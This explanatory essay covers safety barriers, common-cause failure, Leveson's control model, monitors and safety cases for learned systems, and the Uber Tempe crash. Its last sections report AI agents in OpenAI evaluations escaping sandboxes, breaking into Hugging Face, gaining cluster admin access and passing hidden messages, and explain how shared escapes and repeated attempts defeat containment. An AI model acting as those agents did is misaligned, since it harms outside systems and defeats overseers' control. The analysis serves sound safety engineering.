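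Barriers deal with the danger that remains. Proactive barriers act before the harmful event, and reactive ones act after it. If the event is a drone losing power, a second landing sensor is proactive and a parachute is reactive. If the event is the drone hitting someone, the parachute is proactive too, so engineers have to say which event they mean. The balance between the two kinds depends on the machine. Nobody can build an airliner strong enough to survive a head-on collision, so aviation relies mainly on preventing collisions.

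The drones that crashed were Amazon MK30s. According to DroneXL (2025), the previous model, the MK27, had two metal "squat switches" that compressed when the drone touched the ground, confirming the lidar reading. Amazon left them out of the MK30. *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report reprinted by Claims Journal, cites three people familiar with the matter who thought a backup sensor might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called the report misleading and said that it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the MK30 was safer than earlier models.

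Whether the switches would have helped depends on how the software used them. If it stopped the rotors only when the lidar and the switches both indicated that the drone had landed, rain on the lidar could not have brought the drone down by itself. If either signal was enough, a faulty switch could also have stopped the rotors in flight. Requiring both signals creates a different risk, because a jammed switch could leave the rotors spinning on the ground as someone walks up to the drone.

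### What counts as a barrier

Engineers in different industries use the word "barrier" differently. After reviewing their definitions, Sklet (2006), in *Safety barriers*, proposed one that covers any measure, physical or not, that is "planned to prevent, control, or mitigate undesired events or accidents". Prevention makes the event less likely, control limits how far it spreads or how long it lasts, and mitigation reduces its effects. Because a barrier must be planned, a net hung to catch falling drones counts as one, but a hedge that happens to catch a drone does not.

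Sklet divides barriers into passive and active ones. A passive barrier works without taking any action. It may be physical, like a guard around a rotor, or human, like the practice of standing well back from a landing drone. An active barrier has to detect a problem, decide what to do and do it. It may be technical, like a parachute that opens by itself, or human, like a ground crew member pressing a stop button. Passive barriers have fewer ways to fail, since an active barrier fails if any of its three stages goes wrong.

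Barriers can also be classified by how they stop people or machines from doing something dangerous. *Risk plus barriers = safety?* (Hollnagel, 2008) distinguishes physical, functional, symbolic and incorporeal barriers. A warehouse robot might have one of each. A steel fence around its aisle is a physical barrier. A gate that cuts the robot's power when opened is functional, because it sets a condition that must be met before the robot can move. A yellow line on the floor is symbolic, because it works only if people understand it and choose to respect it. A company rule against entering the aisle is incorporeal, because nothing at the scene represents it and it depends entirely on what the staff know.

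Hollnagel's last category includes rules, which also belong to social control. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Barriers Involved in the Safety Management Systems*, trace the concept of a barrier to an earlier definition by Taylor that also includes rules: "equipment, constructions, or rules that can stop the development of an accident".

Sklet partly separates them by counting something as a barrier only if it has a direct and significant effect on the accident. He calls anything with an indirect effect a risk-influencing factor. By this test, a law that requires warehouses to install fences is not a barrier, because it works through the fence. But the rule against entering the aisle still counts as one, because a worker who obeys it is out of the robot's reach. For autonomous machines, it is more useful to distinguish measures by whether they depend on somebody's compliance. A no-fly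 zone printed in a manual works only if the company's dispatcher reads the manual and follows it. If engineers program the same zone into the drone so that it cannot enter, the rule becomes a functional barrier and no longer depends on the dispatcher.

### How well a barrier performs

Sklet recommends describing a barrier's performance by five attributes. The table applies them to a drone's parachute, with invented figures.

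| Attribute | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | How well it does its job when it works | Slows the drone enough that it is unlikely to injure anyone |
| Reliability | How often it works when needed | Opens in 99 falls out of 100 |
| Response time | How long it takes to do its job | Opens fully 2 seconds after the power fails |
| Robustness | Whether it survives the conditions of the accident | Opens even if the drone is spinning or on fire |
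| Triggering condition | What sets it off | A sensor detects free fall |

A barrier can be reliable without being effective. Sklet gives the example of an emergency valve that closes every time but lets some gas leak through. Similarly, a drone's parachute could open every time but be too small to protect anyone.

The parachute's response time determines the minimum height at which it is useful. Ignoring air resistance, an object falls about 20 metres in 2 seconds. A drone that loses power at 60 metres therefore has about 40 metres left in which to slow down, but one that loses power at 15 metres hits the ground before its parachute opens. The parachute protects people under the drone's route but not those near the landing spot, where people are most likely to be standing. The manufacturer would need another barrier there, such as lowering the parcel on a line.

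IEC 61511, an international standard for process plants, defines four reliability targets, called safety integrity levels, for automatic safety systems that act on demand. A system at the lowest level fails between once in 10 and once in 100 demands, and a system at the highest level fails between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000. The parachute in the table, which fails once in 100 falls, is at the more reliable end of the lowest level.

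### Barriers that fail together

Several mediocre barriers can provide excellent protection if they fail independently. Suppose that a drone has three barriers against falling on someone, that each fails once in 100 demands, and that the drone needs them 10 times a year. Harm occurs only when all three fail at once, so the expected number of harmful events a year is

10 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001

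or one in 100,000 years. Now suppose that 5 per cent of each barrier's failures have a cause that disables the other two as well. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The probability of one on any demand is 0.05 × 0.01, which gives

10 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.005

harmful events a year, or one in 200 years. That is 500 times as often, although each barrier is exactly as reliable as before. For a company with 1,000 such drones, it is the difference between one harmful event in a century and five every year.

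Adding barriers does little to solve this problem. A single barrier would allow 0.1 harmful events a year, and the three together would allow 0.005, only 20 times fewer. A fourth barrier with the same weakness would leave the rate at 0.005, because the shared cause would disable that one too. Reducing the share of common-cause failures from 5 to 1 per cent would lower the rate to 0.001. Money is therefore better spent on making the barriers different from one another than on buying more of the same. For example, rain that causes errors in one lidar could also cause errors in a second lidar with the same software, but not in a metal switch.

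Engineers have long known that safety barriers should be independent of one another. Sklet notes that IEC 61508, a related standard, and the chemical industry's guidelines include independence in their definition of a protection layer. He also reproduces a list of requirements from Taylor and Hollnagel, which says that no single cause may affect two barriers. This requirement is hard to meet in practice. SINTEF gives the example of a power cut that disables several active barriers at once, and points out that poor maintenance may have ruined the backup supply as well. Two of Amazon's MK30 drones fell after the same software change, although Amazon says the MK30 has redundant flight-critical systems so that no single point of failure can cause a loss of control. Duplicating a flight computer protects against a broken computer but not against a faulty program installed on every copy, and machine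 learning can make this problem worse.

The shared cause may also lie in the organisation. Leveson (2020) observes in *Safety III* that budget cuts or pressure to increase productivity can defeat all the barriers at once. A diagram of the drone would not show such a cause, because the sensor, the parachute and the software might have no components in common but still depend on the same manager to fund their upkeep.

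### How barriers decay

A calculation made at the design stage describes the barriers only in their initial condition. SINTEF warns that a plant can drift to an unacceptable level of risk if its barriers deteriorate after the authorities have approved it, and that methods for monitoring this drift are less developed than methods for analysing designs. A control gap that the barriers once closed can then reopen without anyone noticing.

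Poor maintenance is the simplest cause. SINTEF's example is the corroded sprinklers on Piper Alpha, the North Sea oil platform that burned in 1988. Sprinklers and parachutes are rarely used, so a fault stays hidden until somebody tests or needs them. If such a fault develops λ times a year on average, and technicians test the barrier every T years, the barrier is out of order for roughly λT/2 of the time. A parachute release that jams once in 50 years will, with yearly tests, fail in about 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01 of demands, the figure in the example above. With tests only every five years, it will fail in about 0.05 of demands. If the company neglects all three barriers in this way, the expected harm rises to 10 × 0.05³, or 0.00125 events a year, which is 125 times the original figure even without common-cause failures.

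People also tend to dismantle barriers that impede a required activity. Busby and Hughes (2003) drew this conclusion in *Effects That Defeat Risk Reducing Measures*, after analysing the 50 most recent accident reports in an oil-drilling industry database. They identified 116 barriers that had existed or should have, and could infer what had undermined 112 of them. On one rig, for instance, workers had removed parts of the protective hoops around a ladder because they needed access there. At Chernobyl, as SINTEF recounts, the operators removed one layer of defence after another to complete a test. A drone company whose obstacle sensor often stops deliveries for no good reason will be tempted to make it less sensitive, so reducing false alarms helps keep the barrier in place.

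A barrier may also change how people behave. In another of the drilling cases, a designer had provided an automatic cut-off in case an operator forgot to stop filling a tank, and the operator reasoned that the device made it safe to walk away. Busby and Hughes explain that both knew what the cut-off did, but the designer saw it as a safeguard and the operator saw it as a way to save effort. If an operator forgets once in 100 fillings and the cut-off fails once in 100 demands, the tank overflows once in 10,000 fillings when the operator stays, but once in 100 when the operator leaves the job to the device.

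According to a broader theory, risk homeostasis, people have a target level of risk and respond to safer equipment by behaving more dangerously until they are back at that level. The drilling study did not test this theory, and the theory is not needed to explain the cut-off case, since the operator may have misjudged the risk. An autonomous machine has no operator who could become careless, but its enablers could. For example, a company that adds a parachute to its aircraft might start flying over crowds it used to avoid.

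All this evidence comes from accidents, so it shows how barriers fail but not how often. Busby and Hughes say that barriers work more often than not. They also caution that accident reports can be biased, for instance because people tend to blame an operator's character and overlook the situation. There is even less evidence on autonomous machines. Of the 113 relevant articles on barriers that Qiao and colleagues found, about 62 per cent concerned offshore oil and gas or transport, where trained staff have usually been present to notice that something is wrong.

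### Accidents that nobody imagined

Hollnagel, who devised the four categories of barrier, doubts that barriers can guarantee safety. He accepts that they are necessary but calls them reactive and insufficient by themselves. By "reactive" he means that every barrier, even one that acts before an accident, is a response to a particular kind of accident that somebody has already suffered or imagined. For example, engineers would protect the MK30 against a false landing signal in the rain only if they had thought of that possibility.

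In *Proactive approaches to safety management*, Hollnagel proposes studying work that goes well as an alternative to the older focus on preventing failures. He argues that everyday work succeeds because people keep adjusting what they do, and that safety management should help them make those adjustments. He calls this approach Safety-II and the older one Safety-I.

Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replies that Safety-I is a straw man. She writes that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who believed that everything could be foreseen, and that engineers call what they have missed "unknown unknowns". She also objects that Safety-II puts almost all the emphasis on human operators, when flexibility has to come from the design of the whole system. This second objection is especially strong for autonomous machines. A nurse who notices that a dose looks wrong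 and checks it is making the kind of adjustment that Hollnagel describes. A drone with no operator has nobody to make such adjustments, so its designers must either build in the ability to adjust or rely on barriers.

Some barriers also depend less than others on designers foreseeing what will cause an accident. The containment building around a nuclear reactor holds in radioactive material whatever the cause, and a parachute can slow a drone whether its rotors stopped because of rain, a bird or a programming error. In general, a barrier close to the victim covers more causes than one close to the start of the accident sequence. A badly chosen trigger can easily remove this advantage. If the parachute opens only when the flight software detects a fall, it will stay closed in a failure like the MK30's, because the software wrongly registers the drone as already on the ground. A separate sensor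 that detects free fall would avoid this.

Researchers who study barriers have adopted part of Hollnagel's criticism. In *Safety barriers in the chemical process industries*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2022) propose assessing barriers by their adaptability and recoverability as well as by the usual criteria. Hollnagel's objection is therefore a good reason to use other safety measures alongside barriers rather than to install fewer barriers.

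### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a more pessimistic argument in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. As SINTEF summarises it, most minor accidents happen because one or two components fail in a predictable way, and barriers deal with these well. Some major accidents happen when several failures interact in a way nobody expected. Engineers cannot check every combination, because a machine with 100 components has 4,950 possible pairs of failures and 161,700 groups of three.

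Perrow thought that two properties make such accidents unavoidable in the long run. The first is interactive complexity, where components affect one another in unexpected ways, for example through feedback loops. The second is tight coupling, where a disturbance spreads quickly because there is no slack to absorb it. A complex system needs people on the spot who are free to improvise, while a tightly coupled one needs a central authority that can respond at once. Perrow argued that no organisation can provide both. He recommended giving up any technology that has both properties, could cause a catastrophe and cannot be redesigned, and he included large nuclear power stations in this group.

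On this view, barriers can make matters worse because each one adds components and interactions. SINTEF gives an example from a gas blow-out at the Norwegian oil platform Snorre A. The crew had shut down the main power supply so that it would not ignite the gas, but this barrier disabled another, because they needed that power to pump heavy drilling mud into the well to stop the gas. The interaction made the accident harder to handle, though the crew eventually regained control of the well with mud.

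Critics object that complexity and coupling are too vague to measure, which makes the theory hard to test. Andrew Hopkins, whose 1999 article SINTEF cites, found that most recent major accidents were not caused by a mismatch between the technology and the organisation. SINTEF gives the example of the train collision at Åsta in Norway, where the railway needed more barriers and it was clear which ones. The inquiry found that the line had no automatic system to stop a train that passed a red signal, so a single error could cause a disaster.

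Todd LaPorte and Paula Consolini challenged Perrow's claim that no organisation can be both centralised and flexible. They reported that aircraft carriers, though complex and tightly coupled, typically complete more than 10,000 landings in six months without an accident. The crew watch one another's work, correct mistakes immediately and let expertise override rank in a crisis. SINTEF did not assess the safety records behind these claims. Even if the claims are right, this solution depends on many trained people who can see each other, and a driverless machine removes them.

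Perrow's theory probably matters more for a fleet than for a single drone. One drone can kill someone but cannot cause a catastrophe on the scale of a reactor accident, and the MK30 crashes involved a short and understandable chain of events. A fleet that receives its software from one server is much more tightly coupled, because the same error can reach every drone within minutes. Perrow advised loosening such couplings where possible. A company could do so by installing each update on a few drones first and updating the rest only after those have flown in bad weather.

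### Safety as a control problem

Leveson agrees with Perrow that many accidents come from interactions, but disagrees that engineering can't prevent them. She attributes the difficulty to the usual picture of an accident as a chain of events. In her example, moisture gets into a steel tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and fragments fly out. An engineer can break the chain at any point, by keeping the moisture out, coating the steel or putting a screen around the tank.

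This picture works less well for software, which doesn't corrode or break. A program follows its instructions exactly, so when it causes an accident, the mistake usually lies in the instructions or in the design around them, and an analyst who looks only for broken parts may find none. If the MK30's software was designed to stop the rotors when the drone reached the ground, it carried out that instruction correctly but on false information.

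Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), treats safety as keeping the behaviour of the whole system within limits, which she calls constraints. A controller, which may be a person or a program, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. To act well, the controller needs a model of the process, a set of assumptions about how it works and what state it is in. Many accidents happen because this model no longer matches reality. One of Leveson's examples is spacecraft software that turns off the descent engines because it registers a landing before the craft has touched down. Essentially the same thing happened to the drones.

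For the drone, the analysis would start with a constraint, such as "the rotors must never stop while the drone is in the air". The engineers would then identify which controller can stop the rotors, in this case the flight software, and work out that it could do so in mid-air if it wrongly registered a landing. They would next examine how the software detects a landing and find that it depends on a lidar, which can give false readings in rain. They could then add a different kind of sensor, or have the software compare the lidar reading with the drone's recent speed and height, since a drone cannot descend 200 feet in an instant.

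This procedure avoids Perrow's problem of endless combinations because it works from the top down. Engineers find each assumption that would make the software act dangerously and make sure that the software has good enough information to correct the assumption. They do not have to list every set of failures that might mislead the software. There are usually far fewer dangerous actions than ways in which components can fail together.

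The method also applies to the people who build and oversee the machine. The engineers who approve a software update are controllers too, and they need feedback from tests in rain to check their assumption that the update is safe in rain. Above them are managers and regulators, whose decisions depend on what the engineers report. Leveson uses the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 to show how control at these levels can weaken. The shuttle programme's purchasing power had fallen by 40 per cent over a decade, while the pressure to launch remained. NASA reduced its safety groups. Because no accident followed for some time, managers became more confident that the cuts were harmless, and the pressure for further cuts grew. This loop weakened many of the shuttle's barriers, but a list of those barriers would not have revealed it.

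Leveson writes that analytical and empirical evaluations have shown her tools to be much more powerful than the older ones, but she invented them, so her judgement needs support from others. Her method also still requires the imagination that Hollnagel said was needed, because someone has to think of the constraint. But a constraint such as "the rotors must never stop in the air" is easier to think of than a specific cause of failure, such as a software update that makes a sensor misread light rain.

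Leveson's method does not produce a probability, which is its main limitation for closing control gaps. It can show that the drone needs a second source of information about landing, but not whether the drone with that source causes fewer than one serious injury per million flights. The barrier calculation does give such a number, but it can be wrong by a factor of several hundred if the barriers have an undiscovered common cause of failure. Engineers can first use Leveson's method to look for common causes, including those in the maintenance budget, and then estimate how often the barriers will fail.

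## Safety engineering for machines that learn

Engineers can check a drone's design against the constraint that its rotors must never stop in the air, because the constraint is short and has no exceptions. Much of what people expect of a driverless car is harder to write down. It should slow for someone about to step into the road, but that person looks much like someone waiting for a friend. Nobody knows how to write a rule that reliably tells the two apart, so developers train a neural network, a program that adjusts itself to fit examples, on recordings of traffic. The car may then drive well, but its engineers have no complete description of good driving to check it against.

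### The semantic gap

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) defines the semantic gap as the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. It attributes the gap to an environment too varied to describe in full, a system too complex to predict, and the machine's taking over decisions that used to depend on human judgement. For example, traffic law may forbid a driver to cross a solid line, yet other drivers expect a car to cross it to get round an obstacle, and a car that stops dead may be hit from behind. A specification that requires the car to obey every traffic law is therefore clear but wrong. One that allows exceptions when obeying would be unreasonable is closer to what people want, but engineers cannot test whether a car meets it.

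Machine learning uses examples instead of rules, so engineers no longer have to specify the behaviour. Burton and colleagues argue that this only moves the problem, because the engineers must instead show that the learned behaviour matches an intention that nobody wrote down. Even when no part is broken, a network may put the probability that an object is a pedestrian at 83 per cent in one video frame and at 26 per cent in the next, although a person could not tell the two frames apart.

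Car makers use separate standards for the two kinds of failure: ISO 26262 for hazards caused by malfunctions, and ISO 21448 for hazards that arise when a car works as designed but its design is inadequate for the situation. ISO 21448 calls a situation that exposes such a weakness a "triggering condition". Low sun that blinds a camera is one example. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) explains that developers have to find as many triggering conditions as they can, deal with each by changing the design or restricting its use, and then argue that the undiscovered ones are rare enough. The standard does not include a method for setting a figure for "rare enough".

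Testers can use statistics to estimate how often new triggering conditions will turn up. Suppose they drive a million miles and meet 40 different conditions, 10 of them only once. A formula devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good uses the number seen only once to estimate that new conditions will turn up about 10 times per million miles. But the estimate holds only if future roads resemble the test roads, and it doesn't show whether the next new condition will be a harmless shadow or a child. Burton and McDermid conclude that engineers need to build machines that can absorb unforeseen events as well as withstand foreseen ones.

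### Restricting where the machine works

The most common way to narrow the semantic gap is to limit what the machine has to do. Its developers define an operational design domain, the places, speeds, weather and tasks for which they designed it, and keep it within that domain. An automated car might drive itself only on certain stretches of motorway, in good weather and without overtaking, or only within a mapped part of a city. This leaves developers fewer situations to specify and test. Burton and colleagues point out that the limits also make the machine less useful, and expect developers to relax them as evidence builds up.

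A domain reduces risk only if something keeps the machine inside it. Uber's test cars in Arizona had two kinds of limit, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software would start driving only on a mapped route, a functional barrier that kept anyone from using it elsewhere by mistake. Uber also ruled out heavy rain and snow, but relied on the person in the car to obey that rule.

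The method also assumes that the developers have listed the conditions that matter. They can choose which roads the car uses but can't control what people do there. Uber's domain covered road types, speed and weather, and a woman crossing outside a crosswalk fell within it. Even a well-chosen domain can change as new vehicles appear or people learn how driverless cars behave. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on three workshops about autonomous systems, stresses that an argument for a system's safety is useful only in the context it was made for. A good safety record in Phoenix is therefore weak evidence that a driverless car would be safe in a city with snow.

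Simplifying the domain can also remove information the machine needs. Burton and colleagues describe AI Clinician, a program that advises doctors on how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give intensive-care patients with sepsis. It uses only data from the electronic record, which doesn't include fluid lost through the skin and breath, so it may recommend more fluid even when a doctor at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much.

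### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Engineers who cannot verify a learned controller can put a simpler program, called a monitor, in charge of it. In a self-driving car, the controller drives while the monitor checks whether the car is about to break a rule that engineers can verify. If so, the monitor takes over.

For a car, the rule might be always to be able to stop before hitting something in its lane. The distance it needs is

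d = vt + v² / 2a

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and firm braking of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 33 metres to stop from 45 mph and about 11 metres from 25 mph. The monitor brakes as soon as an object in the lane comes within that distance. A lower speed limit therefore makes the monitor's job much easier, which is one reason to combine it with a restricted domain.

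Engineers can prove that this rule prevents collisions if the brakes perform as expected, the sensors detect the object and nothing enters the lane closer than d, but the proof does not establish that these conditions hold. If the monitor relies on the same neural network to detect objects, neither program will detect a pedestrian whom the network misses. The monitor needs its own sensors, or at least a different way of detecting objects from the same sensor data.

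A monitor can also watch for trouble before the machine does anything wrong. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who drew up model safety arguments for a British defence laboratory, describe separate guards for the machine's environment, health and behaviour. On a delivery drone, these guards might check, respectively, for excessive wind, a failing sensor and an overly fast descent.

The hardest choice in designing a monitor is when it should intervene. A monitor that waits until someone is in the lane may brake too late, while one that brakes for everybody near the kerb will stop the car constantly. Identifying who is about to cross requires prediction, which is the task the developers needed machine learning for. Monitors therefore work best where a simple rule gives enough warning.

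### Falling back to a safer state

When a monitor takes over, it has to bring the machine to a safe condition, which engineers call a minimal-risk state. For a car this usually means stopping, preferably at the side of the road. Some automated cars instead signal the driver to take over, which relies on the driver being awake and able to work out quickly what is happening.

When a car has no driver, its developers have to decide what it should do in every situation, including those where, as Burton and colleagues note, it cannot reach a completely safe state. A car that stops in a tunnel may cause a collision behind it. A drone cannot simply stop, because hovering uses up its battery. A fallback is useful only if it starts while a safer state is still within reach, so if the nearest clear landing spot is three minutes away, the drone has to turn towards it while it still has more than three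 minutes of power. For a patient with sepsis there may be no neutral option, since withholding treatment is itself dangerous.

### A safety case for one claim

Domains, monitors and fallbacks all rest on assumptions. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough, sets out these assumptions so that others can challenge them. Bloomfield and colleagues use a format that divides a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them directly. A side claim explains why the narrower claims are enough to establish the broad one.

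They also write down reasons for doubt, called defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a recorded failure. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as a biased test. The table shows an invented fragment for a driverless shuttle that travels at up to 25 mph.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On its mapped route, the shuttle stops for anyone crossing who is visible from at least 25 metres |
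| Sub-claim A | It detects such a person at 20 metres or more in at least 99.9 per cent of crossings |
| Evidence for A | 3,000 staged crossings without a miss |
| Sub-claim B | After detection, it stops within 11 metres |
| Evidence for B | Brake tests with a full load on wet and dry roads |
| Side claim | A and B are enough, because 20 metres leaves a margin of 9 metres |
| Undercutting defeater | Nobody in the staged crossings was pushing a bicycle or a pram |
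| Response | Repeat the tests with bicycles, prams and wheelchairs |
| Undercutting defeater | The developers have changed the software since the tests |
| Response | Repeat the tests before each release |

The number 3,000 comes from the formula for failure-free miles, since −ln(0.05) divided by a failure rate of 0.001 is about 3,000. The calculation assumes that the staged crossings are typical of real ones. The first defeater challenges that assumption, and another 10,000 crossings by people with empty hands would not resolve the challenge.

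The claim also does not cover a child who runs out from behind a parked van 8 metres ahead. The full safety case would need a separate claim for that situation, perhaps supported by a lower speed past parked vehicles. Detection at 99.9 per cent also falls short of stopping for "anyone", so a careful reviewer would ask the developers either to put the percentage in the main claim or to add a second barrier for the one crossing in a thousand that the shuttle might miss.

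This openness to criticism is the main advantage of a safety case. Its main weakness is that the people who write it usually want the system approved, and Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias among the sources of doubt. One remedy they mention is a counter-case, an attempt to prove the claim false. They also acknowledge that combining many separate doubts into an overall level of confidence is still a research problem. A finished safety case can show what the developers considered, but not a reason for doubt that both they and their reviewers missed.

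### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when Uber's test car hit her at 39 mph. She died at the scene. The car's sensors had first detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, and they reported no faults. The NTSB reconstructed how the software interpreted what they detected:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
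|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

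Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as a new object and could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company knew that they did. It used motorised dummies to train the operators in its cars to deal with jaywalkers, and the operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely. Uber could therefore have avoided this part of the semantic gap.

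The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, because a false alarm might otherwise make the car brake violently. It gave the operator no warning during that second. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. It still did not brake hard, because Uber allowed hard braking only if it would prevent a collision, not just make one less severe.

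Uber later removed the delay, allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe and let the brakes build up force more quickly. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that these changes alone would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 23 mph, even if the software had not recognised the danger any sooner. At that speed the car would have had about a third as much kinetic energy.

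The car, a Volvo XC90, also came with automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled this whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph in the others. Volvo had an interest in that result, its simulations assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about the highest speed at which the system could detect pedestrians. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course, a standard XC90 either missed the dummy or slowed considerably. Even modest braking might have been enough to avoid hitting Herzberg. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) cites a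 police calculation that she needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to be clear of the car, which takes about half a second.

The remaining barrier was the operator. Uber required her to watch the road, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to react. But while the car was moving, the operator had spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. If emergencies came at random moments, she would have been looking away during about a third of them. Even the lowest safety integrity level for automatic systems in process plants allows no more than one failure in ten.

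The NTSB described the Uber operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times. The better an automated car drives, the less practice its operator gets at intervening and the harder it is to stay alert, so a person watching is a poor substitute for an automatic barrier.

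Uber's decisions had made the operator more and more important. The company relied on the operator to act during the delay in braking and in place of Volvo's system, which it had switched off. In autumn 2017, Uber reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's. Over 11 months, the company had identified 18 operators who broke its rule against using phones. Because it checked infrequently, it had good reason to suspect there were more.

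Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager dedicated to assessing the risks of testing on public roads. Macrae adds that new software could go onto those roads without passing a defined set of track tests, and that operators could not halt testing when they had a safety concern. The barriers failed together because they all came to depend on one person's attention, and nobody was responsible for noticing this. A safety case might have revealed this dependence, because someone would have had to write "the operator will intervene in time" as a claim and then look for evidence.

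When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it left Volvo's emergency braking on. The technical conflict that had justified disabling it was solvable: Uber changed the frequency of its own radars and worked with Volvo on which system should have priority. Uber also put a second person back in each car, monitored the operators' attention in real time, and limited testing to a one-mile loop at 25 mph. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time.

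### AI agents that left their test environments

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks in many steps, for example by writing and running code. Its developers rely on software barriers rather than physical ones. They isolate it in a sandbox, a virtual computer with little or no access to anything outside. They restrict its permissions, so that it can open some files and services but not others. They also monitor what it does, often with a second program that reads the reasoning it writes as it works.

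In July 2026 these barriers failed at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, while it was testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how agents that were supposed to be isolated got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. No human had directed them to do this, and they were mostly looking for ways to pass their test. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also disclosed in July that its agents had reached outside systems during tests.

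The sandboxes had one deliberate opening, an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents found flaws in it that let them reach the internet. They also used it to leave messages for one another, although most agents were meant to work alone. The agents' isolation from the internet and from one another therefore depended on the same service.

OpenAI had other working barriers but, like the developer in Tempe, ran its tests without them. It monitored the reasoning of its models in many training runs, but not in these evaluations. It also ran the tests without many of the safeguards in its commercial products, because it wanted to find out what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), those product safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI also says that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a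 day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate is plausible but flattering, because it is for the monitor in use after the incident, when the company knew what to look for.

OpenAI also had warnings. The first message between agents dates from 12 May, and by late May a team at the company had seen the messages and the forbidden internet access. In early July, heavy activity by the agents brought down the package service. The security team rebuilt it, unintentionally deleting the messages, and testing resumed. The managers who handled the outage did not know what the other team had seen. Within days the agents had found new ways to communicate and get out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

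Most of this account comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, also published a 91-page analysis, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. This excluded the earlier weeks, when people could most easily have stopped the agents.

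OpenAI has since announced stricter isolation, with network controls intended to ensure that one compromised component cannot by itself give access to the internet. It now requires monitoring of reasoning whenever its more capable models use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That may be too slow. During the July incident, one agent that had doubts about running unauthorised code received a message from another telling it to go ahead within six minutes, and it did. OpenAI says that it eventually wants severe alerts to trigger an automatic shutdown. (The industry's wider promises after the incidents are a form of informal social control.)

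### Which assumptions still hold

The barrier calculations in the previous section rest on three assumptions that are weaker for AI agents: that barriers fail independently, that engineers can estimate how often the machine will need a barrier, and that the machine does not adapt to the barriers.

Sandboxes are less independent of one another when the agents inside them can share what they find. Suppose that 1,000 agents work in separate sandboxes and each has a one in a thousand chance of finding a way out. On average, one escapes. There is a 63 per cent chance that at least one agent finds a way out, and if it can tell the rest, all 1,000 can follow. The average then rises to about 630 escapes, although no sandbox has become weaker. Keeping agents from communicating is therefore a separate barrier, and it should not depend on the same equipment as the barrier between the agents and the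 internet.

The number of demands is also hard to predict. A drone needs its parachute only when something goes wrong, perhaps ten times a year, but an agent can test a barrier any number of times. If each safeguard fails once in 1,000 demands, the parachute will fail about once a century, while an agent that makes 10,000 attempts in a single run will almost certainly get past the barrier. Even this estimate is optimistic, because an agent can learn from each failed attempt.

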